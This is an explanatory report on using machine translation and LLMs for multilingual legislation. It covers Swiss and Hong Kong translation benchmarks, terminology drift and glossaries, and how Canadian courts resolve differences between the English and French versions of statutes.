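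The benchmark's laws, headnotes and press releases all have German, French and Italian versions, and some laws also exist in Romansh and English. The headnotes summarise leading decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which also issued the press releases. The researchers matched passages using the paragraph structure of the official web pages, which avoids many of the misaligned pairs found in other collections. The test material includes 20 laws, about 3,800 headnotes and 200 press releases. The researchers preferred short, recent laws available in many languages for the test, so the results may not hold for a long, old, often-amended statute.

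The researchers compared dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate and the open model MADLAD-400, with large commercial LLMs such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, and small open models with and without extra training on Swiss texts. One of their main metrics was GEMBA-MQM, in which an LLM, here GPT-4o, looks for MQM errors and gives a score. Averaged over languages and types of document, the reasoning model o1 scored highest, with 85.8 out of 100, compared with 80.3 for GPT-4o and 53.2 for Google Translate. Training on Swiss texts raised the score of the open model Qwen2.5-32B from 70.3 to 82.8.

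Legal experts from the research team, all with at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law, then scored the best system of each kind. Two experts independently scored each translation for completeness and accuracy. The table compares their average scores with those of GEMBA-MQM for the same translations.

| System | Laws: experts | Laws: GEMBA-MQM | Headnotes: experts | Headnotes: GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
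| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with Swiss training | 85.7 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 75.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | 83.8 | 88.6 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The experts scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost eleven points higher than MADLAD-400 on laws, while the automatic metric GEMBA-MQM gave the two almost the same score. GEMBA-MQM also ranked o1 first on both kinds of text, but the experts preferred Claude. A public body that relied on the automatic score alone could have bought a worse system.

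The experts' published averages don't distinguish a few critical errors from many minor ones. Under their guide, a translation lost 10 points for a legal term that was unusual but correct, 20 for one that was wrong or missing, and 40 for a critical error such as citing the wrong law. A translation that wrongly cited the stock exchange act could therefore still score 60 out of 100. Claude's average of 94.6 on laws could mean one critical error in about every seven translations and no errors in the rest, or one unusual but correct term in about every second translation and no critical errors.

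Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a serious error. Niklaus and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes. The two scores for a translation were identical in nearly half of cases and less than 30 points apart in 92%. The researchers suggest that headnotes are longer and leave more room for interpretation, so scorers can miss different details or weigh them differently.

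The team also built SwiLTra-Judge, which scores translations automatically, to apply the same standards on a larger scale. It gives an LLM the source, the official version, the system's output, the experts' list of deductions and some examples. The best version averages the scores of two small LLMs, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. To test it, the team compared how it and the experts ranked the translations, after removing 32 of the 400 translations because the two experts' scores differed by at least 30 points. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.53, compared with 0.48 for xCOMET and 0.29 for GEMBA-MQM. Telling the LLM how many points to deduct for each kind of error worked better than asking it for an overall score.

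A judge with a correlation of 0.53 can still make many mistakes. On the whole benchmark, it ranked MADLAD-400 first on laws, although the experts had placed it last of the four systems they scored. The judge's top scores were close together and the experts saw only a sample, so either ranking could be wrong. But the judge is not reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing a system to translate a statute.

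An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, tested newer models on about 18,000 sentence pairs from the same collection of laws. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a COMET score of 85.9, and o4-mini reached 84.4. The best small model, Google's Gemma 3 12B with extra training, came close at 83.1. Training small models on worked-out reasoning made them worse, and the score of the smallest, Qwen3.5 4B, fell from 77.1 to 69.9.

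A legal expert also rated 240 translations from 1 to 10. Of the metrics compared with these ratings, COMET correlated most closely, at 0.24, so it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings. ChrF, which works like BLEU but compares sequences of characters, had a correlation of 0.05, or practically none. These figures come from one expert, and if most of the translations were good, there may have been little variation to explain. Even so, they are a poor result for metrics that researchers use to choose between systems.

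The extra training that helped the small models was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several translations and learns to favour those with the highest reward. The reward for translation quality was the ChrF score, so the models learned to match the characters of the official version more closely. The expert's ratings provide no evidence that this made the translations legally better.

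### Hong Kong judgments

Hong Kong's statutes are equally authentic in Chinese and English, but its judgments are not. *Solving the Unsolvable* (Sin, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Judiciary told legislators in the early 2000s that only the original judgment is authentic and a translation has no legal status. The Judiciary also called translating every judgment "unnecessary, unrealistic and not cost-effective". A machine error in a court's own Chinese translation would therefore mislead readers without changing the law.

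Sin and colleagues criticise this policy because judgments contain much of Hong Kong's law, and people who read only Chinese can't consult most of them. They propose that machines translate the judgments and people correct the results. Their prototype used NiuTrans, an NMT system, but in October 2023 they decided to switch to LLMs. They later divided the work into three jobs, all done by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A "translator" drafted the translation, an "annotator" marked its errors using a list of about thirty types, and a "proofreader" corrected them.

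Experienced legal translators rated 25 sentences from one judgment on a scale of 0 to 10. For accuracy of legal meaning, the three-part system scored 9.32 and GPT-4o alone scored 8.91. When a human expert marked the errors instead of the software, the score was 9.16. A sample of 25 sentences is too small to show that software finds legal errors better than an expert does. When the annotator and proofreader repeated their corrections for three or five rounds, the meaning often moved away from the original. Each round gives an LLM another chance to replace an exact phrase with a smoother one.

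*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) expanded the design to seven agents, each an LLM with instructions for one job. One agent divides the judgment into sentences and keeps track of earlier translations. Another looks up legal terms in the Department of Justice's official glossary, and a third writes the translation. Four reviewers then check its meaning, terms, citations and style. The meaning reviewer looks for missing conditions and dates, invented content, and swapped parties, such as "appellant" translated as "respondent". In contract law, "consideration" means what one party gives in return for the other's promise, so the term reviewer would reject *kǎolǜ*, "thinking something over", as a translation. The process repeats until the reviewers have no more objections, which took at most three rounds in the tests.

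Xuan and Kit used 11,099 sentence pairs from 344 Court of Final Appeal judgments, dated 1997 to 2022, and their professional translations. They tried 13 LLMs. With GPT-4o in every role, the xCOMET score was 85.1, compared with 69.4 when GPT-4o translated alone. In a version built on the open model Qwen-14B, removing only the glossary lowered the score from 81.9 to 77.1, and removing only the meaning reviewer lowered it to 78.8. The glossary probably helps because many of Hong Kong's Chinese legal terms are officially fixed, and an LLM can't work out from the English which terms were chosen.

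Ten certified legal translators then compared three Chinese versions of one judgment, a 2021 ruling on bail under the national security law. The versions came from the court's translators, GPT-4o alone and TransLaw. The overall score weighted accuracy of legal meaning at 60%, coherence at 30% and style at 10%. TransLaw scored highest for accuracy and overall, but the court's translation scored higher for coherence and style.

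That is an impressive result for software, but it rests on one court judgment. The court had published both language versions on its website, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. The scoring guide also resembled the Swiss one. In its example, a translation that turns "wounding with intent" into manslaughter loses only four points out of ten, so an average on this scale can't rule out a few errors of that size.

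The remaining errors are more informative than the averages. Xuan and Kit publish one long paragraph from the judgment with the reviewers' marks on it. GPT-4o's version has 13 marks and TransLaw's has nine, so the extra agents seem to have helped. However, the number of marks for changed meaning rose from one to three. In one of these, TransLaw referred to "some" anti-China forces, though the English has no such limit. Most of the other marks concern word choice, style or grammar. A single paragraph can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a translation can have fewer errors overall and still have more of the errors in meaning that matter in law.

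People still want to use such systems because they save money. Xuan and Kit estimate that a professional would charge about $1,390 to translate the bail ruling. TransLaw's computing cost was 35 cents, and paying a person to edit the result would bring the total to about $464.

### The missing error rate

None of the Swiss, Hong Kong or Indian studies reports how many provisions in every thousand come out with a different rule, which a government would want to know before deciding whether to use one of these systems. The studies report average scores, and where experts did mark individual errors, the published results don't separate the ones that change a rule. Wu and colleagues found one hallucination in about 3,000 outputs, but that rate counts only invented or detached content and excludes errors such as using "may" where the rule requires "shall".

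The samples are also too small to establish a low rate. If a lawyer checks a number of provisions and finds no rule-changing error, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about three divided by the number checked. Even if all 400 translations in the Swiss comparison had come from one system and contained no such errors, the rate could have been as high as 7.5 per thousand, which would mean 150 wrong rules in a statute book with 20,000 provisions. Showing that a system makes fewer than one such error per thousand would require checking about 3,000 provisions and finding none.

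Another problem is that even the 2026 studies mostly tested older models. Xuan and Kit's best system ran on GPT-4o, and Singh and colleagues used NLLB, which dates from 2022. Developers have replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with much stronger models. Current models very likely make fewer of these errors, but the old scores don't show how many fewer. A newer model's higher average score might come from better style, with just as many wrong deadlines and missing exceptions.

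Researchers could get better evidence with existing technology by sampling whole provisions instead of sentences, so that exceptions and cross-references stay with the rules they affect. Two bilingual lawyers could then judge whether any case would come out differently under each translated provision, and name the kind of error. At five minutes per provision, checking 3,000 provisions would take each lawyer about 250 hours for one system and one pair of languages.

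## Terminology that drifts within and between texts

Terminology drift is the translation of one legal term by different words within a text, between related texts or over time. Lawyers who check a translated statute one provision at a time can miss it. Suppose one section of an English harbour statute requires the owner of a "vessel" to register it, and another makes the owner of a "vessel" pay for any pollution it causes. The French translation uses *navire* in the first section and *bateau* in the second. Each section looks like a fair translation on its own, but together they seem to describe two kinds of craft.

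### Why legal drafters repeat the same word

Legal drafters use the same term for a concept each time, even if the repetition sounds dull. Stefaniak's *Terminology management and terminology quality assurance* describes the European Union's drafting guide, under which drafters should avoid synonyms and use each term for only one concept.

Courts generally assume that drafters have followed this practice. Under what common law judges call the presumption of consistent expression, a word has the same meaning throughout an act, and a different word probably means something different. In French transport law, a *navire* is a sea-going ship and a *bateau* is a craft for inland waters. Because the translation switches from *navire* to *bateau* in the pollution section, the owner of a cargo ship that leaked oil into the harbour could argue that the section covers only river boats. A court might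 reject the argument, because the presumption gives way to other evidence of what the legislature meant, and the English version has one word throughout.

Sometimes the source text is inconsistent. Stefaniak explains that a translator at the European Commission who finds two terms for what looks like one concept has to ask the author whether the difference is intentional. The translator can't make the terms consistent in one language version alone, because that version would then diverge from the others. A machine translation system normally translates the terms without this check. If the English drafter wrote "vessel" in one section and "ship" in another, and the system translates both as *navire*, the French version loses a distinction that may have been deliberate.

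### Where drift occurs

Terminology can vary within one act when several translators share a long text. Stefaniak reports that NMT also often translates the same term in different ways. People do this too, especially when a long sentence takes up all their attention. *Building from Scratch* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists two English renderings of a single Chinese phrase in China's Trade Union Law, "enterprises and institutions" and "enterprises and public institutions". Someone reading only the English might conclude that only the first phrase includes private institutions.

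**Between an act and its regulations.** In one of Stefaniak's examples, a translator put "annual energy consumption" into Italian as *consumo energetico annuo*. This is good Italian, but the Commission counts it as an error because the basic act defines the term as *consumo annuo di energia*. A legal definition applies to a particular phrase, so a reader who meets a different one can't be sure the definition covers it. Canada's Interpretation Act gives a word in a regulation the same meaning as in the act that authorizes the regulation, but this helps only if the regulation uses the same word.

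The English version of a European Union regulation on airport safety refers to "wildlife", while the French refers to *animaux* (animals of any kind) and the Polish referred to *dzika zwierzyna* (wild game). Polish authorities asked for a broader word so that airports could also act against cats and dogs. The Commission department behind the regulation replied that "wildlife" includes birds but excludes domestic animals, and the Commission's lawyers approved only changing the Polish to "wild animals". They left the French unchanged because the same difference already existed in the international standard on which the rule was based and had apparently caused no trouble. An airport manager who reads only the French version may still think that the rule covers stray dogs.

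Terms also change after translators have used them. Stefaniak recounts that lawyer-linguists renamed a European Union initiative while its founding act was still under negotiation, after the Commission had already translated more than 300 other documents with the old name. Similarly, when a 1985 act is amended, a system trained mostly on recent texts may translate the amendment with a modern term where the rest of the act uses an older one for the same concept, and a court could read the new term as a change in the law.

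Terminology errors are the second most common kind that the Commission's translation department fixes by corrigendum, a published correction to a legal text already in force. They made up 22% of corrected errors in 2020, 17% in 2021 and 24% in 2022. These figures include only errors that someone noticed and reported.

### A simple measure of consistency

One way to measure drift is to take each rendering's share of a term's occurrences, square the shares and add them up:

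$$H = \sum_{i} s_i^2$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of rendering *i*. *TermJudge* (2026), a paper on testing how well systems translate terms, lists this among existing measures as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

If "vessel" occurs 20 times and the French text uses *navire* 18 times and *bateau* twice, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The index is the sum of their squares, 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. It would be 1 if the French text used the same word all 20 times, and 0.5 if it used each word 10 times.

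The legal effect of the two exceptions depends on where they appear, which the 0.82 score doesn't measure. If *bateau* appears only in two section headings, it probably changes nothing. If it appears in the section that makes owners pay for pollution and in the one that sets the fine, a shipowner could try to escape both liability and the fine. The 18 correct renderings make the problem worse, because they establish *navire* as the statute's normal word and make *bateau* look like a deliberate choice.

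A translation with errors can also get a perfect score. One that uses *bateau* in all twenty places scores 1, and so does one that merges "vessel" and "ship" into *navire*, since each English word then has a single French rendering. A correct translation can also score below 1. Killman's example is "larceny", which is broader in American law than its usual Spanish equivalent, *hurto*. Spanish law separates theft without force, *hurto*, from theft with force, *robo*, so a translator may need both words in the same text. The index is useful for finding terms that need attention, but a person must still read the exceptions.

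### Terms that belong to one legal system

"Larceny" is hard to translate because legal systems divide theft differently. Canada has this problem within its borders because Quebec's private law is civil law, based on a code, while the other provinces have common law, based largely on court decisions. Each system exists in English and French, so a federal statute about property has to work for four groups of readers.

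| Common law term in English | Common law term in French | Nearest Quebec civil law terms |
|---|---|---|
| real property | *biens réels* | immovables, *immeubles* |
| life estate | *domaine viager* | usufruct, *usufruit* |
| trust | *fiducie* | trust, *fiducie* |

A life estate is an interest in the land itself that lasts for life, whereas a usufruct (*usufruit*) is a right to use property that someone else owns. A bilingual dictionary might still offer *usufruit* for "life estate", because both let someone live on land until death. If a federal statute required "the holder of a life estate" to admit inspectors and the French version said *l'usufruitier*, a French-speaking Ontarian with a life estate (*domaine viager*) could say that the French version didn't mention her. If she assumed that it did and looked up the word, she would find a duty to make an inventory of the property, which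 comes from Quebec's Civil Code rather than Ontario law.

Even a correct translation of "trust" can change a legal rule. In common law, the trustee has legal title to the property, and the beneficiary has an ownership interest that courts will protect. Under Quebec's Civil Code, neither of them owns the property, nor does the person who set up the trust. A statute that taxes "the owner of property held in trust" can therefore apply to someone in Ontario but to no one in Quebec, although *fiducie* is the right French word in both provinces. Only the drafter can solve this, for example by stating that the trustee pays the tax.

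Parliament sometimes deals with the problem by naming both legal systems' concepts, as in the Federal Real Property and Federal Immovables Act. A translation system may treat "real property and immovables" as a repetition and translate it only as *immeubles*, which would read more smoothly but omit the common law concept. Our Languages' *Machine translation and AI in legal translation* (2026), a post by the legal translator Ann Marie Boulanger, warns that machine translation often handles the two systems poorly when they appear side by side. The post is a practitioner's opinion and reports no test.

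Chinese and Japanese share many characters, but a term written the same way in both can differ in meaning. Meng and colleagues point out that the characters for "patent" in Japanese law, read *tokkyo*, mean a special authorization in Chinese. A system that matched the two terms by their characters would mistranslate an inventor's right as a government permission.

### How an accepted variant becomes a precedent

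Suppose a translation system translates "vessel" as *bateau* in the pollution section. The post-editor accepts the sentence because it is correct French, and the translation memory stores the pair. Two years later, a bill on another port repeats the section. The memory returns the stored sentence as an exact match, so the new act has *bateau* too. A translator looking for a precedent now finds two acts that use the word, and a system trained on both becomes more likely to use it for "vessel".

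Stefaniak documents several steps in this process. Neural machine translation uses terms inconsistently, and its errors are often hard to spot. Commission translators have to reuse the terms of earlier legislation on the same matter. The Commission's translation department analysed corrections made in 2017 and found that translation tools could prevent many errors but also cause some when translators used them badly. Translation memories also offer near matches, so a translator working on a sentence about "interlaboratory" tests can be given the stored translation of one about "intralaboratory" tests. Developers routinely train systems on earlier official translations, and the Canadian government trained its GCtranslate system on government texts.

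The complete loop is an inference, because none of these sources follows a machine-made term from a first draft into a later law or measures whether a retrained system then produced it more often. The last step is likely, since systems favour the translations that appear most often in their training data. For a common word such as "vessel", though, thousands of correct examples would probably outweigh two wrong ones. The risk is greater for a rare or new term, when the first few translations are nearly all the system has to learn from. New European Union terms often become fixed through their first translation.

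Correcting the published act doesn't by itself stop the error from recurring, because the translation memory may still contain the old sentence. Corrected terms can also take time to reach translators. When Stefaniak was writing, the copies of the European Union's term database in Commission translators' software were usually updated only every month or two.

### Imposing a glossary

The most direct remedy is to give the translation system a list of approved terms. The European Union's terminology database, IATE, has about 600,000 records, each for one concept, and more than 6 million terms, according to the European Commission. It can label a term as preferred, admitted, deprecated or obsolete, which helps with drift over time.

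With an LLM, the simplest method is to include a glossary of the relevant terms in the prompt. *TermJudge* tested this with four open LLMs that translated research papers and talks about language technology from English into French. With the glossary, wrong terms fell from 11.7% to 8.4% of all term occurrences in the papers, and from 18.6% to 9.3% in the talks. Another LLM identified the wrong terms. On geology texts, it found only about 61% of the errors that human annotators had marked, so the true rates may be higher. The improvement is more reliable than the rates because it appeared for all four models on both sets of texts.

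With the glossary, the LLMs switched needlessly between synonyms less often, but they slightly more often used one French term where the English had two. In a scientific paper, this might mean spelling out an abbreviation every time, but in a statute that distinguishes a "licence" from a "permit", writing *permis* for both could merge two legal regimes.

A translation system may ignore the terms it is instructed to use. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) tested small models with two kinds of list. The models used the required translation about 40–55% of the time when the list contained specialist terms, but 77–96% when it contained words picked at random from the text. The random words were mostly ordinary, and a system would probably have translated them that way without a list. A vendor could therefore report a high compliance rate by testing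 easy words. The test also counted only exact matches, so some of the specialist terms it marked as missing may have been correct plurals or other inflected forms.

A stricter method forces the term into the output however improbable it is, and this can damage the sentence. If the harbour glossary requires *navire* for every "vessel", a rule about inspecting a "pressure vessel" on board will refer to a *navire à pression*, a "pressure ship". Replacing words after translation can also cause errors. Changing *la licence délivrée par le ministre* to *le permis délivrée par le ministre* leaves a feminine participle with a masculine noun. Stefaniak gives a real case from German, in which a European Union "regulation" is a *Verordnung* but a regulation of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe is a *Regelung*. A glossary with only one translation for "regulation" would make one of them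 wrong every time.

Software can also warn a translator when an approved term is missing, without changing the translation. The Commission's translation department built such a tool, which turns a list of terms into search patterns, and tested it on the defined terms of one regulation in six languages. The tool gave 31 warnings and found all 30 errors. The checker built into the department's translation software gave 129 warnings but found only 16 of the 30. A translator is much more likely to take each warning seriously when there are 31 to read instead of 129. However, this was an internal test on a single act, and Stefaniak notes that the tool is unreliable for short words with several meanings.

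Public bodies could also choose a system by how well it handles their own terms. Hauksdottir and Steingrimsson, in *Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement*, built a test from official documents of the European Economic Area, which extends the European Union's single market to Iceland and two other countries. Their manual check confirmed that the test can help in choosing a system for translating such documents into Icelandic. A general quality score may favour a system that handles the terms less well. In the *TermJudge* experiment, one widely used automatic metric gave its highest score on each set of texts to a translation made without the glossary.

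### Earlier translations and whole documents

A glossary entry shows a term without its context. Retrieval software supplies context by searching earlier translations for similar passages and giving them to the translation system or the translator. A retrieved passage about pressure vessels would show that *navire* is the wrong translation of "vessel" in that context. But retrieval also passes on any errors in the earlier texts, so it is part of the feedback loop as well as a remedy for drift. It works best when somebody has checked the collection and marked which texts are authentic law, which are convenience translations and which legal system each belongs to.

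A system that translates a whole document at once has its earlier translations of a term as context. This should reduce drift within an act, but the context doesn't include the parent act's wording unless that act is supplied too. *TermJudge* drew on ten geology articles that a document-level system had translated into French. Human annotators had examined 3,377 term occurrences and marked 11.0% as the wrong choice of term, and another 3.0% only as inconsistent with the rest of the article. There was no comparison with a sentence-by-sentence system, so the figures don't show how much translating the whole document at once helped. They do suggest that a document-level system can still choose the wrong term far more often than it switches between acceptable ones.

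### Building the glossary with human approval

All these remedies depend on a reliable list of terms, and many pairs of legal systems have none. LLMs can suggest candidate terms, but *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and concluded that they could not replace specialized collections of texts or human checking. Asking the models to justify their suggestions with documents did not reliably improve the suggestions.

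In work released in December 2025, Meng and colleagues combined LLMs with human experts to build a list of Chinese, Japanese and English legal terms. They started from 35 Chinese statutes and their English and Japanese translations. Software agents split the statutes into articles, matched each article with its translations, extracted the terms, filled in missing equivalents and chose among competing renderings. Translators and lawyers reviewed the results along the way and made the final decisions. The process reduced 41,423 extracted entries to 18,845, mostly by merging variants.

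The human review matters because the extracted terms can contain errors. In a test on three of the statutes, between 0% and 7% of the extracted terms were invented, depending on the model and the statute. One model extracted the term "helping commercial publicity" from a ban on helping another business with false or misleading publicity. The term leaves out "false or misleading", which is what makes the conduct illegal, and if the entry reached a glossary, later translations could repeat the error.

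Merging variants is risky too. The researchers recognize that "enterprises" and "enterprises and public institutions" can look redundant but cover different bodies, and they tried to keep variants with different meanings apart. But they don't report how many entries the experts corrected, or how many merged variants turned out to have different meanings. They describe the method as better than manual work but give no figures comparing the two, and they tested the list of terms, not translations made with it.

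The reviewers also did not agree closely about quality. Five experts each rated samples of 100 terms from nine models, and agreement between individual raters ranged from 0.02 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. LLM judges differed too. DeepSeek-v3 scored its own list 90 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 63. A glossary can make one expert's choice binding on every later translation, so a legislature would need to know who approved each term, for which legal system, and whether a second lawyer agreed.

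## How Canadian law treats English and French versions that differ

When the English and French versions of a Canadian federal statute differ, a court has to find a single rule that applies to everyone. Judges usually start with the meaning that both versions share, and this can turn a translation error into the rule.

### The legal basis for two equal versions

Section 133 of the Constitution Act, 1867 requires Parliament and Quebec's legislature to print and publish their acts in English and French. Salembier notes that the Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted this as also requiring them to enact those acts in both languages, and has extended the requirement to regulations. Section 18 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, makes both versions of federal and New Brunswick statutes equally authoritative.

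Section 13 of the Official Languages Act applies the same rule to a longer list of federal texts. In the current Act, the list includes regulations, public notices, certain agreements with provinces, and treaties. The government must try to have treaties authenticated in both languages. Regulations may be especially prone to translation errors, because ministers or the cabinet usually make them without a parliamentary vote.

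A version that began as a translation has the same authority as the version it was translated from. *Conférence annuelle Michel-Bastarache* (Thorburn, 2026), a lecture by an Ontario appeal judge, traces this point to the 1985 ruling on Manitoba's English-only statutes. Once Parliament has passed a French text, it therefore has the same status whether an LLM or a jurilinguist produced it.

Only the enacted text has this protection. The government's website shows consolidated statutes, which incorporate later amendments. If a consolidated statute differs from what Parliament enacted, the enacted text prevails. If someone accidentally drops a word while updating the website, the error therefore misleads readers but does not change the law.

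### The shared meaning rule, step by step

Canadian courts resolve most divergences with the shared meaning rule, which has three steps.

1. **Look for a divergence.** The court compares the whole provision in both languages. If they mean the same thing, there is nothing to resolve.
2. **Look for a common meaning.** If one version is ambiguous and the other is clear, the common meaning is normally the clear one. If both are clear but one covers less, it is normally the narrower one. Sometimes the versions simply contradict each other and have no common meaning.
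3. **Test the result against legislative intent.** The court considers the statute's purpose, its other provisions and its history. A common meaning that conflicts with them can be rejected. If there was no common meaning, this evidence decides the case alone.

The table shows three cases that Thorburn describes.

| Case | English | French | Common meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mac* (2002), on forgery | "adapted": altered, or suitable | *adaptés*: suitable | Suitable | The Court adopted the common meaning |
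| *BCN* (1979), on a tax deduction | "disposed of": transferred or destroyed | *aliénés*: transferred | Transferred | The Court rejected it and followed the English |
| *Khosa* (2009), on judicial review | "may grant relief": a choice | *sont prises*: a duty | None | The Court looked at purpose and kept the choice |

The outcome in *Mac* depended on the word "adapted". The accused had machines that were suitable for forging credit cards, but nobody had altered them for that purpose. Salembier recounts that the Ontario Court of Appeal read "adapted" as "altered", partly because reading it as "suitable" would also cover a pen and paper. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, relying on the French version alone. Salembier checked dictionaries and thought the French word was arguably the ambiguous one.

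### *R v Daoust*: a missing phrase and two acquittals

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Daoust* (2004). The owner and the manager of a pawn shop bought goods from an undercover police officer, believing the goods were stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime under section 462.31 of the Criminal Code. The trial court convicted them, the Quebec Court of Appeal acquitted them, and the prosecution appealed.

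Both versions of the section listed ways of handling criminal property, such as using it, sending it or transferring possession of it, with intent to conceal or convert it. The English version also had a catch-all, "or otherwise deals with", that the French lacked. Sullivan explains in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule* that only the English version covered what the two accused had done.

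The Court found neither version ambiguous, so the common meaning was the narrower French list. It then concluded from the provision's history that Parliament had meant to criminalize every way of dealing with such property. The English version therefore stated the intended rule, and the French version was narrower by mistake. That evidence would normally defeat the common meaning at step three, but the Court applied the French version anyway. It reasoned that the text must be able to support the legislature's intention, and that a court that supplied the missing words would be amending the statute, leaving people unable to know the limits of their criminal liability.

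The prosecution had alleged that buying the goods was a "transfer of possession", which was on both lists. The Court held that the person who hands goods over transfers possession, while the buyer only receives them. Neither accused had committed a listed act, so both acquittals stood. The Court also refused to convict them of attempted laundering, because that would have meant changing the act they were charged with.

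People made this mistake, but a translation system could also drop a general phrase at the end of a long list.

### How a machine error could become the law

Suppose a parliamentary committee makes a late addition to a bill on pest control: "The Minister shall compensate a farmer for any loss of crops or livestock caused by federal spraying." An LLM prepares the French, a hurried official approves it, and Parliament enacts both versions. The French reads:

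*Le ministre indemnise l'agriculteur de toute perte de récoltes causée par l'épandage fédéral.*

The sentence is good French, but it leaves out livestock. A year later, federal spraying kills forty cows, and their owner asks for compensation.

A court would find that both versions are clear and that both cover crops, but only the English covers livestock. The common meaning is therefore crops alone. The court would then look for evidence that Parliament intended a broader meaning, but it may find none because this was a late addition. The Minister's speeches came before the addition, the committee did not discuss it, and the rest of the bill concerns permits for spraying. If so, the farmer would probably lose. Parliament never decided to exclude livestock, but the exclusion would apply to every farmer in the country, including those who had read only the English version.

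The farmer might prove that the French came from an LLM. That would help to explain the omission, but the court couldn't prefer the English merely because it came first. Salembier defends this position partly by arguing that a translator who can consult the officials behind a bill is as likely to be right as a co-drafter. An LLM that received only the English sentence couldn't consult them. He also points out that legislators had both versions in front of them when they voted. That remains true here, but it is little evidence of how many of them compared the two.

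The shared meaning rule usually prevents an error that broadens one version from becoming law, but it can easily let through an error that narrows one. If the LLM had kept the livestock but dropped *fédéral*, the French would have covered private spraying as well. The English would then be the narrower version, and the common meaning would be the rule Parliament intended.

An ambiguous English clause is even more vulnerable. In the earlier example, inspectors may enter "warehouses and shops open to the public", and a translation system writes *ouvertes*, which applies the condition only to the shops. The French is clear, so a court that followed *Mac* would use it to settle the meaning of the English. Inspectors could then enter private warehouses because the system used a feminine ending. The translation would remove the ambiguity even if the drafters had intended it.

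An outright contradiction between the two versions is less likely to take effect unnoticed. The refund clause at the start, with "shall" in English and *peut* in French, resembles the provision in *Khosa*, where the court treated the two versions as having no common meaning and looked directly to the statute's purpose. An applicant could argue that Parliament is unlikely to have intended to let an agency keep the fee for an application it had refused.

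### When legislative intent would defeat the error

The farmer would have a much stronger case if another section of the pest control statute explained, in both languages, how to value dead animals. That section would be pointless if compensation covered only crops, so a court could conclude that the French version was wrong and apply the English.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *BCN*. A taxpayer could claim a deduction for property it had "disposed of", which in English included property it had destroyed. The French *aliénés* covered only property transferred to someone else. Justice Pratte wrote that the preference for a common meaning was one guide among several, and that the narrower version should not prevail where it clearly defeated the statute's purpose. According to Salembier, the Court also noticed that the French text translated "disposed of" inconsistently, sometimes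 with a broader word. Inconsistent terminology usually causes legal uncertainty, but here it helped show which version was unreliable.

Older versions of a statute can also reveal a mistake. In *Jones v. Gamache*, the Court had to decide whether a provision on lawsuits against an "officer of the Crown" applied to a government minister. The French version used *fonctionnaire*, or civil servant, which does not include ministers. Salembier reports that the Court found *officier de la Couronne* in the original French enactment and concluded that later revisions had corrupted the text. A machine error in an amendment might be found the same way if the earlier French was correct, but a wholly new provision, like the farmer's, has no earlier French to check.

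In criminal cases, even strong evidence of Parliament's intent may not be enough. If the livestock clause had created an offence of spraying near "crops or livestock", *Daoust* suggests that a person who sprayed near cattle would escape conviction, even if Parliament's debates repeatedly mentioned cattle.

### Should courts keep the rule?

Salembier mainly objects that the rule ignores how divergences arise. When both versions are clear and one is narrower, the officials behind the bill wanted either the broad meaning or the narrow one, and one drafter got it wrong. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a court that always chooses the narrow version will be wrong half the time.

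He also surveyed 25 decisions of this kind, all from before *Daoust*. Courts chose the broader version in 13 and the narrower in ten. In the other two, they read an exception narrowly, so the provision applied more broadly. Only three of the ten decisions for the narrower version relied on the shared meaning rule. The cases came from books on statutory interpretation, so they aren't a random sample, and some are hard to classify. One concerned a customs duty on "lobster", in French *homard*, which means only lobsters with claws. Salembier counts it among the decisions for the broader version, but Thorburn reports that the court followed the narrower French.

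Salembier does accept a preference for the clear version over an ambiguous one, but for a different reason. A good drafter who receives vague instructions will sometimes ask what they mean, so clear wording is more likely to reflect a real decision. This reasoning works poorly for machine translation, because a system that turns an ambiguous English sentence into clear French usually does so without checking the intended meaning, and may choose a wording only because it is more common. Courts that adopted Salembier's approach could still rely on the word *ouvertes* to determine who may search a warehouse.

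Sullivan objects on behalf of people who rely on the law. When the English is ambiguous, its readers can see that they need to check the French, and readers of clear French can rely on it. When both versions are clear but different, one group will be surprised whichever version prevails. For example, an English-speaking lobster fisher might count on a duty against clawless imports, only to learn that the French version was narrower. Sullivan would therefore keep the presumption for ambiguity and drop it where both versions are clear.

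She thinks *Daoust* reached the right result for the wrong reason. The state had told French speakers that they could rely on their version, so it could not fairly punish someone for conduct that version allowed. When a statute confers a benefit, the same concern for fairness would lead her to favour the broader version instead, so that the government bears the consequences of its own mistake. Under her approach, the farmer would probably get compensation for the cows. Salembier's approach offers no tiebreaker here, because both versions are clear and nothing else in the statute helps to choose between them.

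Supporters of the rule reply that the shared meaning is only a presumption. Michel Bastarache, the judge who wrote *Daoust*, defended the rule in a later book with several co-authors. In Sullivan's summary, they argue that it respects both language communities and that strong evidence of intent can still overcome the presumption. The rule also spares courts from choosing between two official texts that share a meaning. Sullivan answers that a court which decides by purpose doesn't automatically favour either language. Her point is supported by practice in Wales, where English and Welsh statutes have equal status but, according to Thorburn, courts decide by purpose and don't use the shared meaning rule.

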